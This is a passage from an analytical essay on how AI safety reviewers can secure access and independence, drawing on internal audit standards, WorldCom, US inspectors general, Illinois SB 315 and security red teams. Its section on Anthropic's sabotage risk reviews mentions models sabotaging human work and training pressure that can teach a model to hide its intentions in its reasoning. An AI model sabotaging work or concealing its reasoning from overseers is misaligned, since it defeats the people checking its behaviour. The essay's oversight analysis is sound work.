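Defenders of embedding can reply to critics that safety staff can work beside researchers every day while someone outside the research organisation pays them, promotes them and hears their objections. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a version of this in which each leading AI company has an internal team with the access of an employee, independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. The model is bank supervision, which works, according to the paper, because the bank doesn't pay the supervisor, everyone knows the steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product. American national banks do in fact pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but the supervisor is protected because they can't withhold the fees when they dislike a decision.

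At OpenAI, for example, the safety engineers could keep their desks and meetings under Glaese while the board's safety committee set their budget and approved any dismissal of their leader. They would need enough computing power to run their own tests, or they would be in the same position as NASA's safety officers in 2003. They would also need a way to reach the committee without Glaese's permission. These protections have to cover their careers as well as their current pay, since they may want research jobs later. Boeing's delegated inspectors had authority from the aviation regulator, but they were employed by Boeing and lacked that protection.

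The power to halt a launch is harder to combine with embedding. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held alongside their interviews recommended a veto that no other consideration could override. But engineers may talk less freely to a colleague who can stop their launch, and safety staff are embedded so that engineers will talk freely to them. A company could reduce this problem by giving the veto to a small separate group and letting embedded staff bring concerns to it. The engineers would still know that their remarks might reach this group, but they would probably mind less if it rarely used the veto and the embedded staff had helped them fix most problems early.

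## The case for an internal auditor with its own right of access

A company can also give reviewers access by rule. An internal auditor is an employee who works for none of the teams under review and requests records under authority the board of directors has already granted. Engineers may resent a request, but they have to meet it, so they are less able to withdraw access if they dislike the report.

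Most listed companies have internal auditors, who have traditionally audited finances. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, writes their rules. The current version, *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025.

### How the auditor gets access

The chief auditor drafts an audit charter and the board approves it. The charter has to state the audit unit's mandate, its place in the company and whom it reports to. The board and senior managers are supposed to give the unit unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property it needs to carry out that mandate. At an AI company, this could entitle an auditor to logs and checkpoints, and to time with the engineers who can explain them.

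An internal auditor's right of access extends only as far as its mandate. The IIA lets a board limit the audit unit to part of the organisation or to one kind of work, such as checking financial statements. An AI company could therefore fully follow the IIA's standards and still have an internal audit unit with no right of access to its models.

The chief auditor has two reporting lines. The functional line, which covers the substance of the work, goes to the board. The board approves the audit plan and budget, and nobody can appoint or remove the chief auditor without its authorisation. The administrative line, which covers matters such as expenses and personnel, usually goes to a manager, preferably the chief executive, according to the IIA. Managers have more influence over pay, because the board only has to give them its views on what the chief auditor should earn. The IIA does warn against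 basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they review. It also warns against paying them by the number of findings, which is roughly the bonus for disclosure that might follow from Tirole's model.

Suppose an auditor asks for the logs of a training run and the research team stalls. The IIA counts both restricting access to information and failing to provide it on time as interference. The chief auditor would normally raise the matter with senior managers first, partly so that the board gets an accurate account of their position. If they still disagree, the chief auditor must give the board the facts, and the board considers whether to intervene. Even without a complaint, the board must ask whether anyone has restricted the audit unit's scope, access or resources. It should also meet the chief auditor without managers present at least once a year.

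These rules give auditors a remedy for slow answers, which a safety team relying on goodwill lacks. But the auditor can't seize the logs, so the right of access goes unenforced if the directors would rather not quarrel with the head of research.

The standards also say that auditors should not review an activity for which they were recently responsible. If a chief auditor has temporarily run something outside audit, an independent third party must review that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA adds that 12 months may be too short in some cases. At an AI company, a wait that long could leave auditors knowing much less about the system they review. With roughly 110 days between major releases, a researcher who became an auditor and waited a year would return to a system that had been through about three releases.

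### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, shows that an internal audit unit can succeed even with a badly compromised reporting line. Its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, reported partly to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and they exposed improper accounting entries that he had directed. In June 2002 the company announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of expenses into asset accounts during 2001 and the first quarter of 2002. The expenses were mostly routine costs of carrying calls, and recording them as assets made the company look much more profitable.

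WorldCom's internal auditors reported functionally to the board's audit committee, according to AuditBoard, a company that sells audit software. WorldCom therefore had the two reporting lines that the IIA now recommends, but one led to the wrong person, the finance chief. The IIA's current standards give a very similar example of impaired independence, in which a chief auditor reports to the finance chief and audits a department that the finance chief runs.

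Three directors who joined the board after the scandal reconstructed the audit in *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003). Cooper's team decided in late May 2002 to bring forward a follow-up audit of capital spending. On May 29 an employee told the auditors that a gap between two sets of figures was partly due to "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard, but said he did not understand the entries. A second employee admitted recording some of them but was no more helpful. Both knew considerably more than they said, and neither offered the schedules on which their groups tracked the entries. They sent the auditors to the controller, David Myers.

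Myers emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, which would have left out every period in the announcement. The request was a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps an investigator from examining something relevant, and Cooper ignored it.

Gene Morse, a manager on her team, then gained access to the computerised system that held the journal entries. He quickly found the first of the false ones, and said they were easy to spot because they were very large, round sums. The auditors got their evidence from the system, after interviews that had given them a name and several referrals. When Cooper and a colleague confronted Myers on June 17, he admitted that he had nothing to support the entries.

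Cooper also had people to report the evidence to. Early in the audit she had told KPMG, the company's new outside auditor, and Max Bobbitt, a director. On June 20 Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the audit committee for the rest of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. The board fired Sullivan soon afterwards.

Cooper's team found the fraud late. It had begun in 1999, and false or unsupported entries eventually came to more than $9 billion. The team had audited capital spending in 2001, apparently without hearing of prepaid capacity. It found the entries within two months of the resignation of the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and just after KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen, whose audits Beresford and colleagues called inadequate. The auditors were persistent and had access to the system, but they were also somewhat lucky in their timing.

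The investigators found that the board had until then been so passive, and so reliant on Ebbers and Sullivan, that it had little chance of learning about the fraud. According to eWeek, the bankruptcy court's examiner, Richard Thornburgh, concluded that the audit committee had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounts, though he did not recommend legal claims against the committee or the internal audit department. Finance staff who suspected the fraud mostly kept quiet because they expected to lose their jobs if they spoke up. A right to interview them would not have removed that fear, but Morse could read the entries without relying on staff to speak up.

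### What an internal auditor would do at an AI company

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal audit mainly because their directors depend on executives for information. Outside directors work part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor can tell the board how much to trust a chief risk officer's estimate of a risk, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. Schuett cites the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have prevented the crisis.

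Much of the auditor's work would be checking other people's safety assessments. Schuett points out that the people who build a model often run the tests on it during training, and have reasons to play down a worrying result. An auditor could attend the meetings where they interpret results and challenge convenient conclusions. It could examine how the company chose its tests, or check how well results generalise by trying to predict later ones from earlier ones. It could also check whether staff follow the company's safety policy. Pausing development is very expensive, so the people who would have to order a pause have an incentive to decide that their safeguards are good enough.

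Schuett also wants internal audit to take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose manager has threatened to fire them, could go to an auditor outside the chain of command without taking secrets out of the company. The auditor could then tell the board.

An auditor of this kind could help a safety team without doing any of its testing. The auditor could ask whether the team got the checkpoint, computing time and interviews it requested, and report any refusal to the board. The safety team would still depend on the researchers for its daily work, but the researchers would know that the auditor was tracking refusals.

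Gomez and colleagues turned the idea into a more detailed design in December 2025. They divided the possible subjects into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards work | Quickly | High |
| System | Logging, monitoring, access controls and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
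| Governance | Who approves a release and how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest and rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can also miss the most. A company may have an orderly procedure for approving releases while its monitoring fails to record half of what a model does. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels of audit.

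Under the proposed staffing model, an in-house chief auditor can bring in outside specialists. The in-house team keeps the charter, the audit plan and the knowledge of how the company works, while the specialists help with subjects such as sabotage by AI models. Access to the most sensitive material might be limited to in-house auditors, or even to the chief auditor alone, and the specialists would then work from answers checked by those with access. Hiring an outside firm to do everything is quicker to arrange. Monzo, a British bank, began that way in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. But outsourcing the whole audit means either sharing secrets widely or accepting a shallower audit.

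The pace of AI development makes audits hard to schedule. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Even a rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks, roughly 40% to 50% of the usual time between major model releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest automated, continuous checks for systems such as logging, which would also spare engineers repeated requests for the same records.

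They depart somewhat from the profession's ideal on access. They think auditors should have unrestricted access to policies, organisation charts and board minutes, where secrecy has little value. For model weights and training procedures, they accept controls such as supervised sessions and time limits. If the company still refuses, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. This is a sensible compromise as long as the reviewed team doesn't decide what is too sensitive to show. If the head of research decides, the team regains much of the control the charter was meant to remove.

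### Objections

Schuett concedes that few people know both AI and auditing. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and using AI tools to help both. Training would help, but perhaps slowly. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors drawn from a company's technical or safety teams may lack independence when they audit controls they recently helped to design, unless clear cooling-off rules apply. Morse needed little expertise to notice a huge round number in a ledger, but an auditor looking at a training run may not recognise a fault and will ask an engineer on the reviewed team what it means. The auditor then still depends on that team to interpret the systems, even though the charter has secured credentials for them.

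A more basic worry is that the people at the top may not want to hear bad news. Schuett cites research showing that senior managers find informal ways to influence internal auditors, who may also be concerned about their own careers in management. He replies that outside auditors and, eventually, regulation should supplement internal audit. This addresses management's influence over the auditor fairly well, because an outsider can notice when internal reports have become too lenient. It helps less if directors want the release as much as the executives do, because the board will then ignore even an honest report. In that situation, an inspector general, whose access comes from statute, can at least complain to the legislature.

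Internal audit can also become a formality. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known weaknesses unfixed until attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the documents might have been satisfied. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing the systems as well, which requires kinds of access that are harder to provide. Schuett cites a related worry from research on outside audits, that an organisation may care more about looking audited than about the audit itself. Yet he gives good publicity as a reason for an AI company to be the first to set up an internal audit unit. A company that sets one up for the publicity may have little reason to give it difficult work.

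Executives are most likely to object that an auditor would cause delays. Schuett thinks an auditor would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4, and that fixing them could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that haste is costly too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports checking a demonstration, but a long delay has to be justified by harms much worse than an embarrassing answer. Those harms would fall largely on people other than the company's shareholders.

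### Anthropic's internal review team

The closest practice at an AI company is probably the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's methods for making models safe could fail. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage human work, focusing on Claude Opus 4. It asked the team for an internal review, as a pilot of a possible future accountability process, and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review (Anthropic, 2025).

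In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman describes how internal reviewers assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. They had all the information that the writers had, checked the facts, did their own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was in effect a critique. According to the report, both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the evidence and arguments. The writers did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published the reviews alongside the report without waiting for everyone to agree. Publication gives internal critics some protection, since outsiders can see if the company has overruled them.

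METR received the internal review in both full and redacted form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's report but gives no verdict on the internal team's work, so METR's agreement with the report's conclusion is not an endorsement of the internal review. The two reviews were also not fully separate, because METR had read a draft of the internal one.

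One correction shows why full access may not be enough. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The evidence was already inside the company, but no one checked it until METR asked a specific question.

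In 2026, the Stress-Testing Team reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again shared a draft of that review with the outside assessor, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The internal team could also read the passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, as could the company's technical employees more broadly. The team's access seems to come largely from Anthropic's openness towards its staff. That openness may work as well as a charter while it lasts, but executives could presumably narrow the access without asking the board.

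The team differs from internal audit most clearly in whom it serves. Anthropic's accounts of the reviews mention no charter and no direct reporting line to the board. Under the company's July 2026 policy, the board sees internal comments on a Risk Report only after two executives have made their decision. An internal auditor with the same criticisms could take them to the board before the release.

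### The EU code and what companies have disclosed

European rules now push developers towards something like internal audit. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. Commitment 8 applies to companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale. As Gomez and colleagues explain, these companies must make someone responsible for assessing whether their methods of finding, reducing and monitoring such risks are adequate. They must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the work, and how to organise them.

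The same commitment also requires the company's management bodies to check whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money and computing power, as well as access to information and knowledge. This covers much of what a safety team needs, and it puts the matter before people senior to the reviewed team. But it does not give the safety team a right to unrestricted access, because the company decides what is enough.

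No leading AI developer appears to have disclosed an internal audit unit that covers the safety of its models. Schuett found none in 2024, though he relied on public information and acknowledged that a company might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still described a gap in company-wide assurance. Some developers belong to listed companies, such as Alphabet, where internal audit is normal, but auditors who check a parent company's accounts don't necessarily examine its AI tests. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, which may give it reason to build an internal audit unit for its finances. Its board would then have to decide whether the unit's charter should also cover model safety.

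## The case for a right of access set in law: inspectors general

A board that writes an audit charter can also rewrite it, and may want to when an audit becomes awkward. Legislators can stop a board from removing a right of access by making it law. The US Congress did this for the federal government in 1978 with the Inspector General Act. Under the Act, many agencies have an inspector general, an official who audits the agency's programmes, investigates misconduct by its staff and has a legal right to see its records. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, in offices the agencies provide, so they need much the same things from their colleagues as a safety team at an AI company does.

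### How the Inspector General Act works

Under the Inspector General Act (U.S. Code, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*), an inspector general is entitled to timely access to all the agency's records and other materials that relate to the programmes the inspector general oversees. Another law can restrict this right only if it expressly mentions the inspector general. Congress added this rule in 2016, after a long dispute at the Justice Department.

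The right to people's help is weaker. An inspector general can request information or assistance, and the agency head must provide it "insofar as is practicable" unless an existing statute or regulation forbids it. The inspector general reports unreasonable refusals to the agency head, even though the agency head may have ordered them.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents and objects from outside the federal government, for example from a contractor who may have overcharged, and federal courts can enforce these subpoenas. Congress barred them from using subpoenas on federal agencies, so they must find another way to get files from any agency, including their own.

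In practice, an inspector general who is denied access usually complains to Congress. Inspectors general write a report every six months, which the agency head has 30 days to pass on to Congress with comments. According to the U.S. Code, the report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including through its budget or by restricting or significantly delaying access. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the inspector general writes to the agency head immediately. The agency head must forward the letter to Congress within seven calendar days and can attach a rebuttal.

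The agency head has general supervision over the inspector general, but usually may not stop an audit or investigation. Agency heads also may not give inspectors general any responsibility for running the agency's programmes, so that inspectors general don't have to review their own work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) sets out both rules. Congress sees both the budget each inspector general requested and the amount the president proposes, and an inspector general can add a warning if the difference would seriously hamper the office.

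Congress made an exception for the Justice Department, which it brought under the Act only in 1988. The attorney general has authority over the inspector general in any review that needs sensitive information about matters such as open criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources or intelligence. The attorney general can block access to that information or stop the review, but must give the inspector general written reasons. The inspector general must then send Congress a copy within 30 days, according to the U.S. Code.

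### The Justice Department dispute, 2010 to 2016

For more than 20 years, the US Justice Department gave its inspector general very sensitive files, including material on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. In *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, then the inspector general, told the Senate how this changed. His testimony is one side's account, but the department's own legal opinion confirms what the two sides disagreed about.

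In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers decided that the inspector general was not entitled to grand jury evidence, wiretapped conversations or certain credit information. They listed about ten other categories that might be off limits, such as medical records and communications between lawyers and clients. FBI staff then checked requested files for protected material before releasing them, so the bureau under investigation read the evidence before the inspector general did.

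The department let the attorney general or the deputy attorney general grant permission to see grand jury, wiretap and credit records, but only if they found that the inspector general's review would help them manage the department. An inspector general whose findings might embarrass the department's leaders therefore had to convince them that the review would be useful to them.

Horowitz's office got the records in the end every time, but sometimes months late, and he usually had to take the matter up personally with the head of the bureau concerned or the department's leaders. The reviews affected included:

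- Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let traffickers buy guns
- the sharing of information before the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013
- the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of confidential sources
- the department's handling of sexual harassment complaints
- two investigations into whether the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers

This record shows that vetting delayed findings but not that it changed them, although an investigator who has to fight for months over each file may well ask for fewer.

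In May 2014 the deputy attorney general asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, to settle the question. After 47 inspectors general complained in a joint letter that August, Congress acted without waiting for the office's answer, adding a clause to the department's 2015 budget that forbade spending money to deny the inspector general timely access. The FBI kept to its legal position, and Horowitz reported four more failures to provide records on time.

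The Office of Legal Counsel largely sided with the FBI in an opinion finished on July 20, 2015, and its argument was serious. Congress had protected wiretaps, grand jury evidence and credit records with detailed laws that listed who could see them. An official who wrongly disclosed grand jury evidence could be held in contempt of court. The Inspector General Act contained only a general right to "all" records, and courts don't usually read a general law as cancelling a specific one unless Congress clearly meant it to. The office found no clear sign of that in the Act's text, and it found evidence in the legislative history that Congress had expected other secrecy laws to limit the right of access.

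The lawyers concluded that the department could lawfully share the records with the inspector general in most reviews, including reviews of how its leaders supervised law enforcement. It could not share them when the review had little or no connection with law enforcement (or, for the credit records, with counterintelligence). The lawyers said they were deciding what the law allowed, not what access would be good policy.

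In the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015), Horowitz objected mainly that the office would now need the department's permission to see records it needed to investigate the department. He also warned that the same reasoning could be applied more widely, because preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure. Agencies were already trying similar arguments. The Commerce Department's lawyers had withheld records because, they argued, releasing them might break another statute, and the department's inspector general could not complete an audit as a result.

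The attorney general and her deputy promised to support a change in the law, which suggests that they were also unhappy with the result. In December 2016, Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which overrode the opinion by stating that inspectors general have access despite any other law, unless that law names them. Congress kept a special procedure for grand jury evidence. When another agency's inspector general asks for it, the attorney general has 15 days to decide and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as harm to an open prosecution. The Justice Department's own inspector general is exempt from this procedure.

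The inspectors general won, but it took about six years. AI companies have their own equivalents of the secrecy laws, such as promises to customers about their data and confidentiality agreements with suppliers. If a safety team has a right to "all logs" but a privacy policy forbids staff to read customers' conversations, a cautious lawyer could reasonably tell the engineers to withhold the logs. Whoever drafts the right of access needs to specify which confidentiality rules it overrides.

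### The CIA's search of a network used by Senate investigators

Congress's own investigators had a different problem in the same years, because the agency they were investigating controlled how they read its files. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its files at a building it had leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up with a separate drive for the committee's own work. Contractors read the documents before the CIA released them to the committee, which eventually received more than six million pages.

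In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already received were missing. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that the CIA had removed about 900 documents or pages that year, and had apologised. The staff also found an internal CIA review of the same files, which in her view supported some conclusions the CIA disputed. The CIA believed it had never meant to share that review. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's drive to find out how the staff had got it.

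The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first rejected accusations that the agency had spied on the Senate. In July 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly gained access to the committee's drive. The inspector general also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. Brennan apologised. A board he appointed recommended punishing no one, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

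The committee had finished its main report more than a year before the search, so the search can't have changed the report's contents. But even a Senate committee, with legal powers that no corporate safety team has, depended on the agency it was investigating for credentials and computers. The agency could take back documents and look at what the investigators had collected. Safety staff are in a similar position when they analyse logs on machines that the reviewed team administers, since that team may be able to see which records they have opened and infer what they suspect. A company could have a different team run the reviewers' workspace and record every visit to it.

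### The removals of January 2025

The Act does little to protect an inspector general's job. The president can remove inspectors general but must notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand and give a detailed reason specific to each case. On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Donald Trump fired 17 of them without doing either. The Independent reported that each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". It also reported that the firings left inspectors general in place at only two cabinet agencies. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the fired officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

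The agencies then cut off the inspectors general from their devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lawsuit that eight of them brought. They could no longer log in by that evening or soon after, although they had held a legal right to every record in their agencies that morning.

In a September 2025 ruling quoted by CBS News, Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." But she declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give Congress the required notice and remove them again after 30 days. She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case about the president's power to dismiss officials. By late July 2026 the lawsuit was still open, and she was scheduling the next round of arguments.

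The notice rule therefore gives Congress a month to object, but does not give an inspector general lasting job security. Some of the replacements had close ties to the people they now oversee. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, report that Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before Trump made her that department's inspector general. She may be perfectly objective, but her appointment would call for great caution under the IIA's standards for internal auditors.

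Inspectors general have issued fewer reports since then. Katz and Alms found that cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15% fewer audits in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, and about a quarter fewer investigative reports. Staff losses may explain much of the fall. The average cabinet inspector general's office has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, reported in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). We also can't tell from these counts whether the remaining reports are more lenient.

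### Refusals to cooperate in 2025 and 2026

An inspector general's office can keep working after its leader has gone. At the Education Department, whose inspector general was among those fired, the staff began reviewing the department's mass layoffs in April 2025. On May 23, their acting leader wrote to Congress that the department had refused to provide most of the documents she had requested and had just cancelled interviews with department employees (Education Department Office of Inspector General (2025)). According to her letter, the department said the documents concerned internal deliberations and matters before the courts. It would reschedule the interviews only if a department lawyer sat in, which her office had long refused to allow because employees may say less in front of their employer's lawyer.

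Her office had planned to start publishing results that summer. The Education Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of U.S. Department of Education Changes in Staffing and Operations* came out in June 2026, almost 15 months after the end of the ten-week period it covers. It opens with a scope limitation. FedScoop reported that the investigators worked out who had lost their jobs partly by looking people up in Microsoft Office and Teams. They counted at least 1,579 departures among 3,902 employees, and at least 352 of those departures were not layoffs. The department's press release had already put voluntary departures at 572.

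The department replied that court orders had constrained it. The inspector general's office answered that it had been asking since the start how sharing documents with its own investigators would breach any order, and had never received an explanation. The investigators could count missing employees without help but could not establish why officials had ended particular contracts, which would probably have required candid interviews.

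Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, kept his job in January 2025, but on March 2, 2026, he wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, lists 11 refusals. Several concern direct access to a database rather than extracts from it. The Transportation Security Administration gave his auditors extracts from the system that screens airline passengers, but they could not check whether the extracts were accurate. Immigration officials cut off his office's access to a database it had used for about ten years, both for audits and to decide what to audit next.

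In another case, Cuffari's investigators needed access to a counterintelligence database for a criminal inquiry. The department offered access on conditions that would have revealed details of the inquiry to people who might be connected with its subjects. Cuffari could not accept those conditions without risking the investigation. Requiring a reviewer to justify each request can reveal the reviewer's suspicions to the party under review, even though the requirement seems reasonable.

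Homeland Security could lawfully have refused some of these requests. Much like the attorney general, its secretary can withhold sensitive records or stop a review if she gives written reasons, which the inspector general passes on to the president and Congress. Cuffari said no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Instead, the department's general counsel asked him for more justification, under a six-variable test that Cuffari said had no basis in the Act. The general counsel thought Cuffari wanted unlimited access to every system and might go on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari answered in his letter to Congress that his office states the subject, scope and aim of every audit in writing at the start. Two days later, Kristi Noem, the secretary, denied blocking him and said he only had to explain what he needed.

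The right covers only relevant records, as the department points out, so someone has to judge what is relevant. But if the department judges, it can refuse indefinitely without using the formal power that would require it to explain itself to Congress. Noem had also asked Cuffari for a list of all his open cases, including criminal ones, so that she could consider ending some of them.

Reporting directly to Congress does not guarantee access either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf and is not part of any agency. It spent 18 months examining how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had handled data at six agencies. Four gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld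 records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, adds that two agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. The GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether DOGE followed the security rules.

A legal right of access evidently still has to be enforced. When an agency refuses access, an inspector general depends on Congress to impose consequences, and Congress was much more willing to do this in 2014 to 2016 than in 2025 and 2026. The right still has some value when Congress does not act. The public knows about these refusals because inspectors general had a duty to report them, and the investigators could say exactly which records they had not seen. A safety team that relies on goodwill might have recorded the same gaps as ordinary delays, or not at all.

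### What a company could copy

The rule most worth copying is probably the one about written refusals. Suppose a research director doesn't want a safety team to see the training methods for a new model. The company could allow the refusal only if the director signs a notice giving reasons, which the safety team would then copy to the board. The director could still protect a real secret, but a weak excuse would look bad in writing. The company should also treat silence as a refusal after a fixed number of days. The Inspector General Act requires "timely" access without defining "timely", and inspectors general often waited several months for records they eventually got. A safety team that waits that long may be reviewing a model the company has already replaced.

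A version of the seven-day letter would also be easy to adopt. A safety team that found a serious danger would write to the chief executive, who would have a week (or less, if the launch is sooner) to forward the letter to the board. At Anthropic, internal criticism reaches the board only after the release decision. Under this rule, the board would receive a warning of serious danger before that decision. The company could also bar the investigators from building or running the safeguards they review, as Congress bars inspectors general from running programmes.

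Much else about inspectors general does not apply to investigators inside a company. Inspectors general have two audiences, the agency head and Congress, who often belong to rival parties or at least have different interests. In a company, the board hears the investigator's complaint, appoints the executives it concerns, and can dismiss the investigator. The directors' duties to shareholders may also give them reasons to want the release. Outsiders may never learn of the dispute, whereas inspectors general publish most of their reports and Congress can hold hearings on them.

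Some AI companies have a body that could also receive the investigator's reports, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the trust had to approve the dismissal of the chief safety investigator and was told whenever the investigator was refused access, executives would find it harder to suppress a complaint. The 2025 firings of inspectors general suggest that the trust's approval should be required, because a duty to give notice can be ignored and a court may not reverse the dismissal. A contract that guaranteed the investigator several years' pay after a dismissal would also help, though it would protect the person more than the investigation. The company could presumably amend any of these protections, since it would have created them. A legislature could write them into law and choose a public body to receive the reports.

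### Illinois's SB 315

The closest to such a law for AI developers is SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026. It will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

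The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the law concerns the safety framework that each developer must write and follow. An auditor might therefore check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, and find nothing wrong even if it promised too few. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit more broadly, as an examination of the models' risks and the measures against them.

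The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, these include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor can therefore read the redacted passages and judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

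"Reasonably necessary" is a narrower phrase than the "all records" of the Inspector General Act, and the disputes in Washington show how much can depend on who interprets such wording. "Materials" is also vague. It clearly covers documents and probably logs, but less obviously a login to a live monitoring system, a checkpoint to test, or an hour with the engineer who built the monitor. A developer doing the minimum could hand over extracts, as the Transportation Security Administration did, and the auditor would have the same difficulty checking them. The auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026), which are reasonable in themselves but written by the company.

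SB 315 sets stricter rules on independence than companies have set for their own safety staff. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must also have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can presumably hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient that an inspector general, whose budget comes from Congress, does not have.

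The biggest difference from the Inspector General Act is who reads the findings. The developer has to publish only a high-level summary of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper found no provision that expressly entitles any state body to see it. So the auditor may learn a lot about a company's safety work without any public official reading the details. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring the auditor to send the state the full report and a list of everything the developer declined to provide.

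## The case for access agreed before each exercise: security red teams

A security red team attacks an organisation's computer systems or buildings at the organisation's request, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The team settles the terms of access before it starts, which avoids most arguments about access later. An inspector general, by contrast, may spend months arguing with an agency over one database. The red team's permission has to come from people senior to the defenders, because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual.

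Senior management authorises the test. The testers and the organisation then agree on rules of engagement, which set out the targets, methods, dates, contacts and limits. The few people in the organisation who know about the test form a control team, which manages it from day to day. Everyone else works as usual and treats anything suspicious as a real attack.

This arrangement might well appeal to a safety team that depends on the team it reviews. The defenders can't refuse the testers a login or answer their questions slowly, because they don't know a test is under way.

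### The EU's rules for testing financial firms

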